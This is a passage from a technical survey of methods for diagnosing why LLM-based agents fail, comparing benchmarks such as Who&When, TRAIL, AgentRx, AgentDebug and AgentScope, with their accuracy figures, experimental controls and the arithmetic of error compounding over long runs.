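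Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because an agent usually acts many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. A developer who learns only that the web-browsing agent was responsible may still have dozens of steps to read.

People found the task difficult too. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it and marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their first labels as uncertain. They then discussed these cases until they agreed.

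*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a broader task, in which a model had to find and classify every error in a run. The 148 runs came from GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use, and SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Annotators found 841 errors in them, an average of 5.7 per run. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3 per cent on GAIA and 5.0 per cent on SWE-bench for getting both the location and the type right. Three of the eight models could not process the SWE-bench logs, which exceeded their context windows.

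Many of the errors in TRAIL were minor. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42 per cent of the total, and about 44 per cent of errors in the wider group that includes them had little impact. In the SWE-bench runs, the researchers also added restrictions, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke errors. A model could therefore find most of the errors in a TRAIL run and still fail to identify which one caused the failure.

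Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. However, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, published in October 2026, still describes LLM judges as expensive and potentially unreliable on long trajectories.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake in a failed run decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps so that they are correct too, would make the run succeed. The earlier steps stay unchanged. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the decisive error.

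Read literally, this definition includes mistakes the agent has already corrected. Suppose an agent searches for the wrong name, notices, searches again correctly and then misreads the result. Correcting the first search and everything after it would lead to success, so the first search would count as the decisive error even though it was harmless.

The annotators also had to judge from the logs what a correction would have achieved. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) criticizes such labels because they assume a perfect way of correcting a step, which annotators do not have. It also argues that several errors can together cause a failure, so it allows a set of steps as the answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also allows several steps per run, and scores the judge's explanations as well as its choice of steps.

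AgentRx keeps a single step but skips failures that the agent recovered from. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, define the critical failure as the earliest one in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. They illustrate the difference with a Who&When run by Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator assigns work to specialized agents:

1. At step 3, WebSurfer, the browsing agent, could not reliably open the documents it needed. Who&When labels this step as the failure.
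2. At step 17, WebSurfer failed to download and search a PDF. The orchestrator later gave the job to FileSurfer, an agent for working with files.
3. At step 33, FileSurfer had downloaded the PDF but tried to open it at a made-up location where no file existed. Barke and colleagues label this step.

Their label better explains this outcome, because the system had found a way around WebSurfer's problem. A developer might still want to repair WebSurfer, since the system may not find a workaround in the next run.

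Barke and colleagues also call the critical failure "unrecoverable", which is a stronger claim than the trajectory supports, because an agent that did not recover might still have been able to. In this run the PDF had been downloaded, and FileSurfer might have found it by looking through the folders. In another Magentic-One run, the annotators marked 22 failures between steps 5 and 120 and chose step 5, where WebSurfer failed to find an arrival time, as the critical one. The system kept trying for more than a hundred steps. Finding out whether it could still have succeeded after step 5 would require restarting the run from there.

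### 170 runs and nine categories

The AgentRx benchmark contains 170 failed runs. Of these, 39 come from τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop, 42 from Flash, a system for diagnosing incidents in cloud services, and 44 from Magentic-One. The annotators developed their categories on these three settings and then applied them unchanged to another 45 runs drawn from MAST and Who&When, a mixed set called RelWork. (Barke and colleagues also ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST trajectories.)

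The table shows how often each category was the decisive failure, as a percentage of the runs in each setting.

| Category | Meaning | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | RelWork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent skips required steps or adds unplanned ones | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Invention of new information | It makes up, changes or omits facts | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
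| Invalid invocation | It sends a malformed tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It draws a wrong conclusion from a result | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstands the goal or its limits and plans wrongly | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Under-specified user intent | Information needed for the task is missing | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool can do what is asked | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
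| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocks the agent | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| System failure | A tool or service cannot be reached | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

Malformed tool calls are almost never the root cause, whereas mismatched data formats were the most common root cause in the bug reports that Shah and colleagues studied. One likely reason is that a malformed call usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again. The reported zero for τ-bench is doubtful, however, because the paper's own example of an invalid call as the root cause comes from a τ-bench run.

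Three annotators independently labelled 30 runs, and Cohen's kappa for each pair was between 0.87 and 0.93, which is very high agreement. Some boundaries between categories are still hard to follow. In one τ-bench run, a customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose. The agent wrongly treated partial cancellation as possible and cancelled the whole order. The annotators called this intent–plan misalignment. The agent had identified the customer's request correctly but got the shop's rules wrong, so another reader might choose the first category.

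AgentRx assigns only one category to each decisive step. *AgentAtlas* (2026) adopts the nine categories but adds separate labels for the source of the error and its impact. A misread result might cause a wrong answer in one run and a privacy leak in another, and a single category would not record that difference.

### From log to diagnosis

AgentRx first converts the log into a numbered list of steps that records which agent acted, which tool it called and what the tool returned. Systems write their logs in different formats, so converting them to a common one lets the same program check them all.

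It then uses a language model to generate constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should satisfy. Global constraints come from the tool descriptions and, if there is one, the policy document. AgentRx generates them once. A global constraint for a shop might require the customer's confirmation before any cancellation. Dynamic constraints depend on the task and on what has happened in the run so far, for instance that a total must match the prices a tool has just returned. At each step k, AgentRx uses both sets:

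constraints at step k = global constraints ∪ dynamic constraints for step k

Every constraint has two parts. The guard determines whether the constraint applies at a given step, and the assertion is the condition to check. The result is one of three values:

- skipped, if the guard does not apply
- satisfied, if the guard applies and the assertion holds
- violated, if the guard applies and the assertion does not hold

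For the invented refund agent, a constraint could have a guard that selects any step that calls the payment tool and an assertion that the latest lookup gave the order's status as "returned". AgentRx would skip this constraint at steps 1 to 4 and find a violation at step 5, when the agent paid €90 for order 1128.

Some assertions are short programs, while others need a language model to interpret the text. In τ-bench, one check of the second kind applies before the agent cancels, exchanges or changes anything. The model looks for an earlier message that described the action and the order, and for the customer's explicit agreement. It marks each requirement as clearly met, clearly broken or unclear. Only a clearly broken requirement fails the check, so there are fewer false alarms but some real violations are missed.

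AgentRx saves each violation in a validation log with the step number and the evidence. The judge receives this log along with the task, the trajectory and, in some configurations, a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each category. For example, the questions for an invalid invocation include whether the tool explicitly reported a malformed request and whether the real problem was a lost connection.

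The judge is instructed to find the first failure and then look for later signs that the agent resolved it. If the agent did, the judge moves on to the next failure; otherwise, that step is the decisive one. The judge may disregard a violation that the rest of the trajectory contradicts. Microsoft's *AgentRx* code saves the output of every stage, so a developer can inspect the constraints and evidence behind a diagnosis.

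### The T-shirt count

In one τ-bench run, the agent calls a tool named get_product_details, which lists all the variants of a T-shirt and marks which are in stock. The agent miscounts and tells the customer that 11 options are available.

AgentRx generates a constraint whose guard selects the agent's message about T-shirts at step 7. The assertion is a short Python program that:

1. extracts the number before the word "available" in the agent's message, which is 11
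2. searches backwards for the latest output from get_product_details
3. counts the variants marked as available
4. returns "true" if the two numbers match.

They do not match, so AgentRx records a violation at step 7. The violation shows the judge where the agent's statement contradicts the tool output, and the category is misinterpretation of tool output. The judge does not have to count the variants itself, which a language model could get wrong just as the agent did.

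If no number comes directly before "available", the program uses the first number anywhere in the message, which could be a price or an order number. The program would then report a false violation for a correct answer. This is one reason to let the judge overrule the log.

The annotators had also marked an earlier failure in this run. At step 3, the agent discussed products before verifying the customer's identity, although the shop's policy required verification first. The run is used as an example of a misread tool output, so the annotators evidently did not consider the missing check decisive. A security reviewer might find it the more serious problem, but the decisive step is the one that explains why the task failed, and an agent can break a rule without failing the task.

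### Results by setting

Barke and colleagues ran each configuration three times, with GPT-5 as the default model. They compared AgentRx with the same judge given no constraints or checklist. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge chose exactly the annotated step.

| Setting | Runs | Judge alone (% correct) | Best AgentRx configuration (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 29.9 | 42.7 |
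| Flash | 42 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| RelWork | 45 | 51.9 | 61.5 |

Of the 170 runs, AgentRx identified the correct step in about 95, and the judge alone in about 83. The gain is modest, and the table probably overstates it because, for each setting, it shows the configuration that did best on the same runs used for the comparison. A developer with a new agent would have to choose a configuration in advance.

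The best configuration for Flash used only the checklist, so the constraints did not contribute to that result. Finding the step is also easy in Flash because its runs have a median of three steps, so a random guess would be right about a third of the time.

The paper's main claim is a larger improvement, averaging 75 per cent over prior work in finding the step. On τ-bench, the Who&When method, adapted to this setting, scored 18.8 per cent. AgentRx scored 23.9 percentage points higher, but the judge alone accounts for 11.1 of those points. Across the four settings, AgentRx's average relative improvement over the judge alone is only about 19 per cent. The comparison with Who&When also favours AgentRx because the labels follow AgentRx's definition of the decisive step.

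The advantage on τ-bench was larger in an earlier version of the paper, which used 115 runs in all. In that version, AgentRx scored 54.0 per cent and the judge alone 32.2. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, a March 2026 blog post based on that smaller benchmark, reports an improvement of 23.6 percentage points over prompting baselines. In the revised comparison, AgentRx's gain over the judge alone is smaller than that in all four settings.

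The earlier experiments still show what each kind of constraint contributes. On τ-bench, global constraints alone raised step accuracy from 32.2 to 41.4 per cent, and dynamic constraints alone raised it to 43.7 per cent. Using both gave 48.3 per cent with the standard judging procedure. The shop's written policy and the checks that AgentRx could derive only from the run itself both helped.

In the same experiments, AgentRx chose a step within five of the annotated one in 83.9 per cent of τ-bench runs, compared with 66.7 per cent for the judge alone. A typical τ-bench run has 36 steps, so a developer who starts reading near the suggested step would often save time even when that step is wrong.

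The benefit does not depend entirely on GPT-5. With OpenAI's o3, violations and the checklist together raised step accuracy from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent on τ-bench and from 61.9 to 69.8 per cent on Flash, but brought no improvement on Magentic-One. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, adding the violations improved the choice of category by 5.6 to 8.7 points on τ-bench and Flash, but results on the other two settings were mixed.

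Annotating the 170 runs by hand took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes per run. An AgentRx diagnosis cost about $0.18 when AgentRx generated all the constraints in one pass over the trajectory, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. Generating new constraints at every step requires more model calls. Even so, a diagnosis costs little compared with 22 minutes of an expert's time, provided that the expert does not have to redo it.

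### Why the judge picks the wrong step

Some violations are false alarms, but a real violation can also mislead the judge because, as Barke and colleagues found, it may be a symptom of an earlier failure. In the refund run, the payment at step 5 violates the constraint on the payment tool, but the agent had already chosen the wrong order at step 3. To find the decisive step, the judge has to trace the order number back to that choice. If it selects the step with the clearest evidence, it will choose step 5 instead.

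A constraint can also miss the fault. If the order database had swapped the two statuses, the payment would have satisfied the constraint, because AgentRx reads only the trajectory and, like any such checker, has to treat the tool's output as true.

Longer runs can accumulate more symptoms. The Magentic-One runs contain 6.7 failures on average, compared with 1.3 in τ-bench. In the earlier experiments, adding violations to the judge's input lowered its step accuracy on Magentic-One from 31.8 to 25.0 per cent. When the researchers kept only runs of up to 50 steps and generated constraints step by step, adding violations raised accuracy from 42.0 to 45.7 per cent. Because they changed both the run length and the generation method, the result does not show which mattered more. Coding runs may be even harder to diagnose. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes their trajectories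 as full of verbose code and redundant program structure, and names RootSE as the first benchmark for diagnosing them.

Errors can also spread within the diagnosis. Barke and colleagues tested judges that chose a step and then a category, or the reverse. A wrong first choice limited the second choice, and in most settings a judge that chose both together did as well or better.

AgentRx's clearest weakness is in diagnosing under-specified user intent. This is the most common category in τ-bench, with 13 of the 39 runs, and AgentRx's accuracy on it was zero. Even if AgentRx had diagnosed every other run correctly, it could not have scored above 67 per cent on τ-bench.

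One of these runs suggests a reason. The simulated customer asked for a black lamp, but the task instructions did not specify which of several black lamps to order. The annotators marked this point, step 24, as the decisive failure and attributed it to the user. At step 27, the agent changed the order too early, which locked it and prevented the customer from also exchanging a backpack. A constraint can detect the premature change because the agent took a forbidden action, but there may be no such action to detect at step 24, where a detail was missing.

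The label at step 24 also depends on knowing which lamp the benchmark expected. In a real shop, the agent could have asked the customer, and the checklist includes a question about whether the agent failed to ask for information it needed. The category can therefore cover both a badly written task, which calls for repairing the benchmark, and an agent that should have asked a question, which calls for repairing the agent.

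## AgentDebug and AgentScope: testing a diagnosis by changing the run

A trajectory doesn't show what the agent would have done if one step had gone differently, so a judge that only reads the trajectory has to guess. Researchers can test the guess by changing the run. In a corrective rerun, they fix the suspected error and let the agent try again, and a success supports the diagnosis. In fault injection, they plant a known error in a successful run and see whether a diagnostic program finds it. AgentDebug uses corrective reruns to repair failed runs, while AgentScope uses fault injection to measure its diagnostic accuracy. Both tests need controls, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck, and planted errors may differ from natural ones.

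### AgentDebug's five modules

Zhu, Liu and colleagues first described AgentDebug in 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Its taxonomy sorts errors by the part of the agent's work in which they arise. The project's code page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, lists typical errors for each module:

| Module | Function | Typical errors |
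|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recalling what happened earlier | Invented memories, failed retrieval, oversimplified summaries |
| Reflection | Judging results and progress | Misread outcomes, wrong belief about how far the task has got |
| Planning | Deciding what to do next | Inefficient plans, ignored constraints |
| Action | Turning the plan into a command | Wrong format, wrong parameters, a command that doesn't match the plan |
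| System | Everything around the agent | Step limits, tool failures, errors in the environment |

Four of the five modules describe the agent's own behaviour, which falls mostly in the top layer of Lin and Zhang's stack. As in Li and colleagues' grid, the label depends on why the refund agent wrongly chose order 1128. Misreading the lookup result would be a reflection error, and ignoring the condition that the headphones had come back would be a planning error.

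### From diagnosis to rerun

AgentDebug first uses a language model to examine every step and list the possible errors in it. A second stage uses the trajectory and this list to pick the critical error that led to the failure, then writes feedback about it. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the agent then reruns from the step with that error. In the refund run, AgentDebug might pick step 3 and advise the agent to compare each order's status with the customer's request. The agent would then redo that step with this advice in its context.

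Picking out the critical error is the hard part. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 failed runs from Who&When and AgentDebug's own benchmark and found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, of which one per run was critical. The agents had repaired 62 per cent of the other errors, and another 7 per cent were never corrected but had no effect. In one such case, an agent miscounted four search results as two but never used the count.

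*AgentDebugX*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, later turned the method into an open-source toolkit that detects errors, identifies the cause of the failure, proposes a recovery and reruns the agent. The toolkit diagnoses failures over several rounds of investigation.

### The reported gains and a retest

AgentDebug's benchmark, AgentErrorBench, contains 200 failed runs that experts annotated. Of these, 100 come from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, 50 from GAIA and 50 from WebShop, a simulated shop. The *AgentDebug* conference abstract reports 24 per cent higher "all-correct" accuracy than the strongest baseline and 17 per cent higher accuracy in finding the step, but doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

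The third figure, a 26 per cent improvement in task success after feedback, is explicitly relative. An agent that solved 40 per cent of its tasks before feedback would solve 50.4 per cent after it, a gain of 10.4 percentage points. The code page gives the improvement as "up to" 26 per cent, so the typical gain may be smaller.

Qi and colleagues retested AgentDebug with the open model Qwen3-235B and compared it with the same model reading the trajectory on its own:

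| Source of the failed runs | Model alone (% exact step) | AgentDebug (% exact step) |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| GAIA | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| WebShop | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 42.8 | 26.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 17.4 | 10.5 |

AgentDebug improved results a lot on ALFWorld and slightly on GAIA and WebShop, but worsened them on the two kinds of task outside its own benchmark. Qi and colleagues have a competing method, and AgentDebug might do better with a model its developers had tuned it for. Even so, the losses are large enough that a developer should test AgentDebug on a few hand-labelled failures from their own agent before relying on it.

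### Luck and plain retries

*A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) treats a root cause as isolated "with high confidence" if the agent succeeds after an edit. That is too strong for a single rerun. Agents often behave differently on a second attempt, so the relevant quantity is a difference between two rates:

effect of the correction = success rate with the correction − success rate of plain retries

Suppose plain retries of the refund agent from step 3 succeed six times in ten, and corrected reruns nine times in ten. The correction then adds 30 percentage points, but most of the successful reruns would have succeeded without it. Luck matters more when there are several attempts. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, three independent attempts have a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³) of at least one success. So the plain retries must get as many attempts as the corrected reruns.

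Agents can recover from many failures by simply retrying. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents repeated attempts at ALFWorld tasks and varied how often they saw a written reflection on their earlier failures. The published counts imply that, of 58 tasks that failed at first, agents recovered 24 when they never saw the reflection and 26 when they always did. Showing it most of the time worked best, with 33 recoveries. Without the reflection, 37.6 per cent of retries were exact repeats, compared with 10.9 per cent with it.

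Any new text might break such a repetition, even text with no useful advice, so a neutral message of the same length is a better control than no message. Wrong advice can be worse than none. *Honest Lying* (2026) studied ALFWorld agents that kept relying on false explanations of their failures. When the researchers made these agents quote the failed step before planning again, the agents did as well on one type of task as agents with no memory of the failure, but they did not improve on the hard tasks.

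Qi and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback on customer service and software tasks. The percentages they report correspond to 57 failed runs, of which the agent recovered 28 with their more careful diagnoses, 24 with a diagnosis from a simple prompt, and 20 with a general reflection. The experiment didn't include retries without feedback, so it doesn't show how many of the 57 would have succeeded anyway.

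### Feedback that gives away the answer

Feedback can also rescue a run by supplying the solution. If AgentDebug told the refund agent to pay for order 1182, the agent would succeed even if the diagnosis was wrong about why it had picked 1128. A tester can separate these explanations by restarting the agent from step 3 several times under each of these conditions:

| Added to the agent's context | What a higher success rate than plain retries would suggest |
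|---|---|
| A neutral message of the same length | New text of any kind helps |
| "Refund order 1182" | The answer is enough without a diagnosis |
| "Compare each order's status with the request" | The advice works without the answer |
| Equally detailed advice about an unrelated step | Advice helps even when it has the wrong target |

The third condition supports the diagnosis only if it does clearly better than the first and the last.

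Another control is to use the feedback on different tasks, which rules out the most direct way of leaking an answer. Qi and colleagues collected feedback from one third of their tasks and gave all of it to the agent for the remaining two thirds. Success rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, about half the gain from rerunning the same tasks. The test sets were small, and the gain on airline tasks amounts to two more successes in 33. Feedback from the simple prompt lowered success on airline tasks.

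A rerun also has to start from the right state of the world. If the refund agent has already paid €90, deleting step 5 from its history doesn't bring the money back. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested this with 319 saved runs in which an agent had stored a wrong value. In one condition, the researchers rewrote the history as though the agent had made the correct call, but left the wrong value in place. In another, they told the agent about the mistake, the correct value and the state that still needed repair. Both conditions revealed the correct value, so knowing it can't explain the difference in results. A third condition added a neutral message exactly as long as the one describing the mistake.

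The cleaned history did harm. Agents with that history used up their 24 steps in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 60 per cent with the honest message. Restarting the refund agent properly would mean reversing the payment and deleting the false note from memory, or telling the agent that both still exist.

More reruns don't solve this problem. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports that averaging two reruns instead of using one slightly reduced the damage from random noise, but that averaging can't generally remove a systematic difference. If the payment is still in place in every rerun, they will all have the same bias.

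### Several corrections may rescue the same run

Even if a well-controlled rerun succeeds, that doesn't prove the failure began at the corrected step. In the refund run, an instruction at step 5 to check the order's status before paying would prevent the wrong refund, even though the mistake occurred at step 3. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore credits a diagnosis for an effective intervention, without claiming that the diagnosis found the earliest cause.

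*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that different edits could each repair the same failed task. DoVer splits a run wherever the agent makes a new plan, suggests what went wrong in each part, edits the plan or an instruction, and continues the run from there. In Magentic-One, it turned 18 to 28 per cent of failed attempts into successes, and it confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 per cent of the proposed diagnoses. The rest were inconclusive. A failed rerun refutes a diagnosis only if the agent carried out the correction, and a browsing agent can't carry out even a clear instruction if it lacks the ability to do so.

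Some failures can't be traced to a particular step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer service runs by an agent using the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 runs had one. In the others, the agent had given up or stopped while success was still possible, so a good enough correction at almost any point could have made the run succeed.

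The share of failures with a critical step depends heavily on the agent and the task. It was 87 per cent for GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. A benchmark that assigns a critical step to every failure cannot measure this variation.

### AgentScope's ten failure modes

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, took a different approach with AgentScope, which checks a trajectory against a fixed set of rules. Its taxonomy has ten modes in three dimensions, according to where the failure shows up:

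| Dimension | Mode | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Wrong context | The agent relies on irrelevant, invalid or invented information |
| | Instruction unfollowing | Its output does not meet the instructions |
| | Insufficient context | The model's input lacks information it needs |
| | Context miss | The agent overlooks information in its history |
| Control flow | Termination miss | It carries on after finishing |
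| | Premature termination | It stops too early |
| | Step loop | It repeats steps without making progress |
| Action | Action mismatch | It does something that contradicts its reasoning |
| | Invocation issue | It calls a tool incorrectly |
| | Execution failure | The tool or action fails while running |

AgentScope first converts the trajectory into a graph. Each node is one step, with the role of the agent that performed it, its content, and a structured summary of its purpose, reasoning, action and result. The summary also records signals such as missing information or task completion. Arrows lead from each step to the steps that depend on it. In the refund run, arrows would lead from the choice at step 3 to both the memory note at step 4 and the payment at step 5. Unlike a numbered list of steps, the graph would show that the payment doesn't depend on the note.

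It then checks ten "neural invariants", which resemble AgentRx's constraints but are fixed in advance, one for each failure mode. A language model helps to evaluate them. The rule for action mismatch looks for this violation:

∃ n_t ∈ N_action, n_(t−1) ∈ N_reason : ¬aligned(purpose_(t−1), action_t, tool_t, arguments_t)

The rule flags an action step n_t if its action, tool or arguments do not fit the purpose stated in the reasoning step directly before it, n_(t−1). The function "aligned" prompts a language model to check whether the type of action fits the purpose, whether the tool suits the task, and whether the action advances it. If the refund agent decided to check an order's status and then called the payment tool, this rule should flag the payment.

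In the refund run, however, the agent decides to refund order 1128 and does so, so there is no mismatch. The short definition of context miss fits the mistake better, because the status was in the lookup result. But the written rule for that mode is narrower than the definition. It applies only to steps where the agent says that information is missing, and the refund agent never says this. Another rule might still catch the error.

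AgentScope keeps all the violations it finds until the last stage, when a model selects the one that best explains the bad outcome. With GPT-4o, diagnosis time ranged from about 25 seconds for a four-step run to 750 seconds for a 120-step run. The search for loops took the most time because it compares many pairs of segments.

### AgentErrata: planting errors in successful runs

To measure AgentScope's accuracy, Bi and colleagues built AgentErrata, a dataset of agent runs with errors planted in known places. They collected runs by three agent systems on web research, website tasks and software repair, and kept only the successful ones. A language model judged which failure modes could plausibly occur in each run. The team then planted errors from all ten modes in roughly equal numbers.

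For an error in a single step, they replayed the run and inserted the error at the chosen point. For errors that depended on several steps, they also edited the finished trajectory to make it consistent. The planted errors had to make the whole task fail. People checked every result and discarded the unreasonable ones, which left 303 trajectories.

The results below are for diagnosis without access to the task's correct solution. The models used alone also received the list of failure modes.

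| Measure | GPT-4o alone | AgentScope with GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 alone | AgentScope with GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step (%) | 2.80 | 30.03 | 3.63 | 31.35 |
| Failure mode (%) | 20.63 | 43.56 | 18.15 | 45.87 |

Bi and colleagues emphasize two results that measure different things. The first is AgentScope's accuracy at finding the step, which ranges from 28.38 per cent for exact matches to 54.13 per cent for answers within three steps. The second is GPT-5.1's accuracy at naming the failure mode, which is 18.15 per cent when the model works alone. The comparable figure for AgentScope is 45.87 per cent. They call GPT-5.1 the best-performing model, but GPT-4o alone scored slightly higher at naming the failure mode.

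Random guessing among ten equally common modes would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The scoring formula also counts a diagnosis as correct if any mode it lists is correct, so a method that returns more than one mode has an advantage.

The tenfold advantage in finding the exact step probably overstates the improvement. In a similar test without the list of modes, GPT-4o found the exact step in 2 per cent of runs, came within one step in 4 per cent and within three steps in 24 per cent. Most of its near misses were two or three steps away, perhaps because it named a different step from the label for the same error. *AgentAtlas* suggests that a similar gap may arise because some models name the result that reveals an error, while the label marks the decision that caused it. Within three steps, AgentScope with GPT-4o scored 50 per cent, about twice as high as the best method without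 it.

### Are planted errors like natural ones?

AgentScope's advantage was much smaller on natural failures. With GPT-5.1 on Who&When's automatically generated systems, it found the labelled step in 25.4 per cent of runs, the same rate as when the model read the log step by step. On the hand-built systems it did slightly worse, at 22.4 per cent against 24.1. With GPT-4o it did better on both sets, but by a much smaller margin than on AgentErrata.

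Bi and colleagues attribute the GPT-5.1 result to the labels, because Who&When usually marks the first mistake while AgentScope picks the most consequential one. That probably explains part of the result, but AgentErrata also favours AgentScope, because its planted errors come from the same ten modes that AgentScope's rules check for. A fairer test would use errors copied from real failures or chosen by people who don't know the rules.

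The mix of errors is also artificial. Incorrect tool calls make up about a tenth of AgentErrata, but AgentRx's annotators almost never found one to be the decisive failure in a natural run. Testers could weight the results by how often each type of error occurs in the agent they want to diagnose. Bi and colleagues also started from successful runs, deliberately avoiding most of the distracting errors that Qi and colleagues found in natural failures. To include such distractions, testers could plant errors in runs that already contain smaller, repaired mistakes.

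Editing a trajectory can leave traces, such as a later message that doesn't respond naturally to the planted error. A diagnostic program might then detect the edit instead of the error. One control is to make harmless edits of the same kind in other successful runs and count how often the program reports a failure. Another is to plant the error during the run, so the agent can react to it.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) plants faults in live runs by intercepting an agent's calls to its tools, models and other agents. A separate file lists each fault that takes effect and serves as the answer key. This method is better suited to faults such as a tool timing out or a task going to the wrong agent than to natural mistakes in reasoning.

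A method can also find some planted errors from their position alone. Premature termination, for example, tends to occur at the end of a run. On Naagarajan and Streif's three test sets where agents mostly gave up, a rule that always named the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best such rule. This comparison would make AgentErrata's step scores easier to interpret.

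*Diagnosing Failure Root Causes in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Systems* (2025) combines natural failures with interventions. Experts labelled 307 failures, then checked the labels with targeted repairs. These repairs give better evidence for the labels than reading alone, provided that they pass the controls for luck and leaked answers.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests the diagnosis itself by building new tasks that should trigger the same failure. If an agent analyses data correctly but never delivers the requested file, ProbeAgent can set a task with different data and another file format. For the refund agent, a tester could create new customers who each have one returned and one delivered order for the same product. If the agent keeps picking the delivered order, the diagnosis has predicted new failures, and feedback from the original run can't have revealed the answers.

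## Experiments that follow an error through training, memory and other agents

Researchers can use planted errors to test a diagnosis, and also to see where an error spreads and what it causes, by comparing runs that contain the error with otherwise identical runs that don't. A log of natural failures usually shows only that two errors occurred together.

### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.99. If the steps are independent and the agent can't repair a mistake, the run succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate H, the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen success rate s if it gets each step right with probability p:

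H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has about a one-half chance of completing a 69-step task, and at 99.9 per cent accuracy it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An improvement that would hardly show in a test of single steps therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

Real agents repair many of their mistakes, but a mistake may also make the next one more likely. The table below adds both effects to the example, using invented rates. An unrepaired error still makes the run fail. A repaired error does no direct damage but stays in the context, and in the last column it raises the error rate of every later step from 1 to 5 per cent.

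| Errors the agent repairs | Success if the error rate stays at 1% | Success if it rises to 5% after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| Half | 61% | 46% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 80% |

Repairing half of the errors raises the success rate by 24 points if errors don't cause more errors, but by only 9 points if they do. Without repair, the two columns are equal because the first error already makes the run fail, and later errors only add to what an investigator has to read.

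### Do mistakes in the context cause more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a simple addition task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, more than half the runs of even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, contained a mistake.

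Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the context could explain the drop, so the researchers tested this by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a set share of them wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

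With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it occurred in larger models too. The evidence is causal because the researchers set the error rate themselves and always compared the same turn.

Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. Qwen3 models in thinking mode did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training made them less inclined to continue a pattern, or because their context no longer contained the reasoning from earlier turns. Removing the history also helped ordinary models, but prompting them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

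Many agents now run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning on small slips may matter less than it did in 2025. But these models can still reuse a wrong value from an earlier step, a kind of error that this experiment's scoring deliberately excluded. If the refund agent chose the wrong order number at step 3, it would refund the wrong order at step 5 even if it made no new mistake. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of error, in which an uncertain guess enters the context and the agent treats it as established in later steps. Its remedy stores the agent's stated doubts next to each step. The paper tests this remedy but doesn't measure how often errors spread this way.

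### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

If every step of a task carries the same risk of failure, an agent's success rate falls exponentially with the task's length. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that agents have a half-life, which is the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which they succeed half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord called the evidence "merely suggestive", but argued that if this model was right, the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

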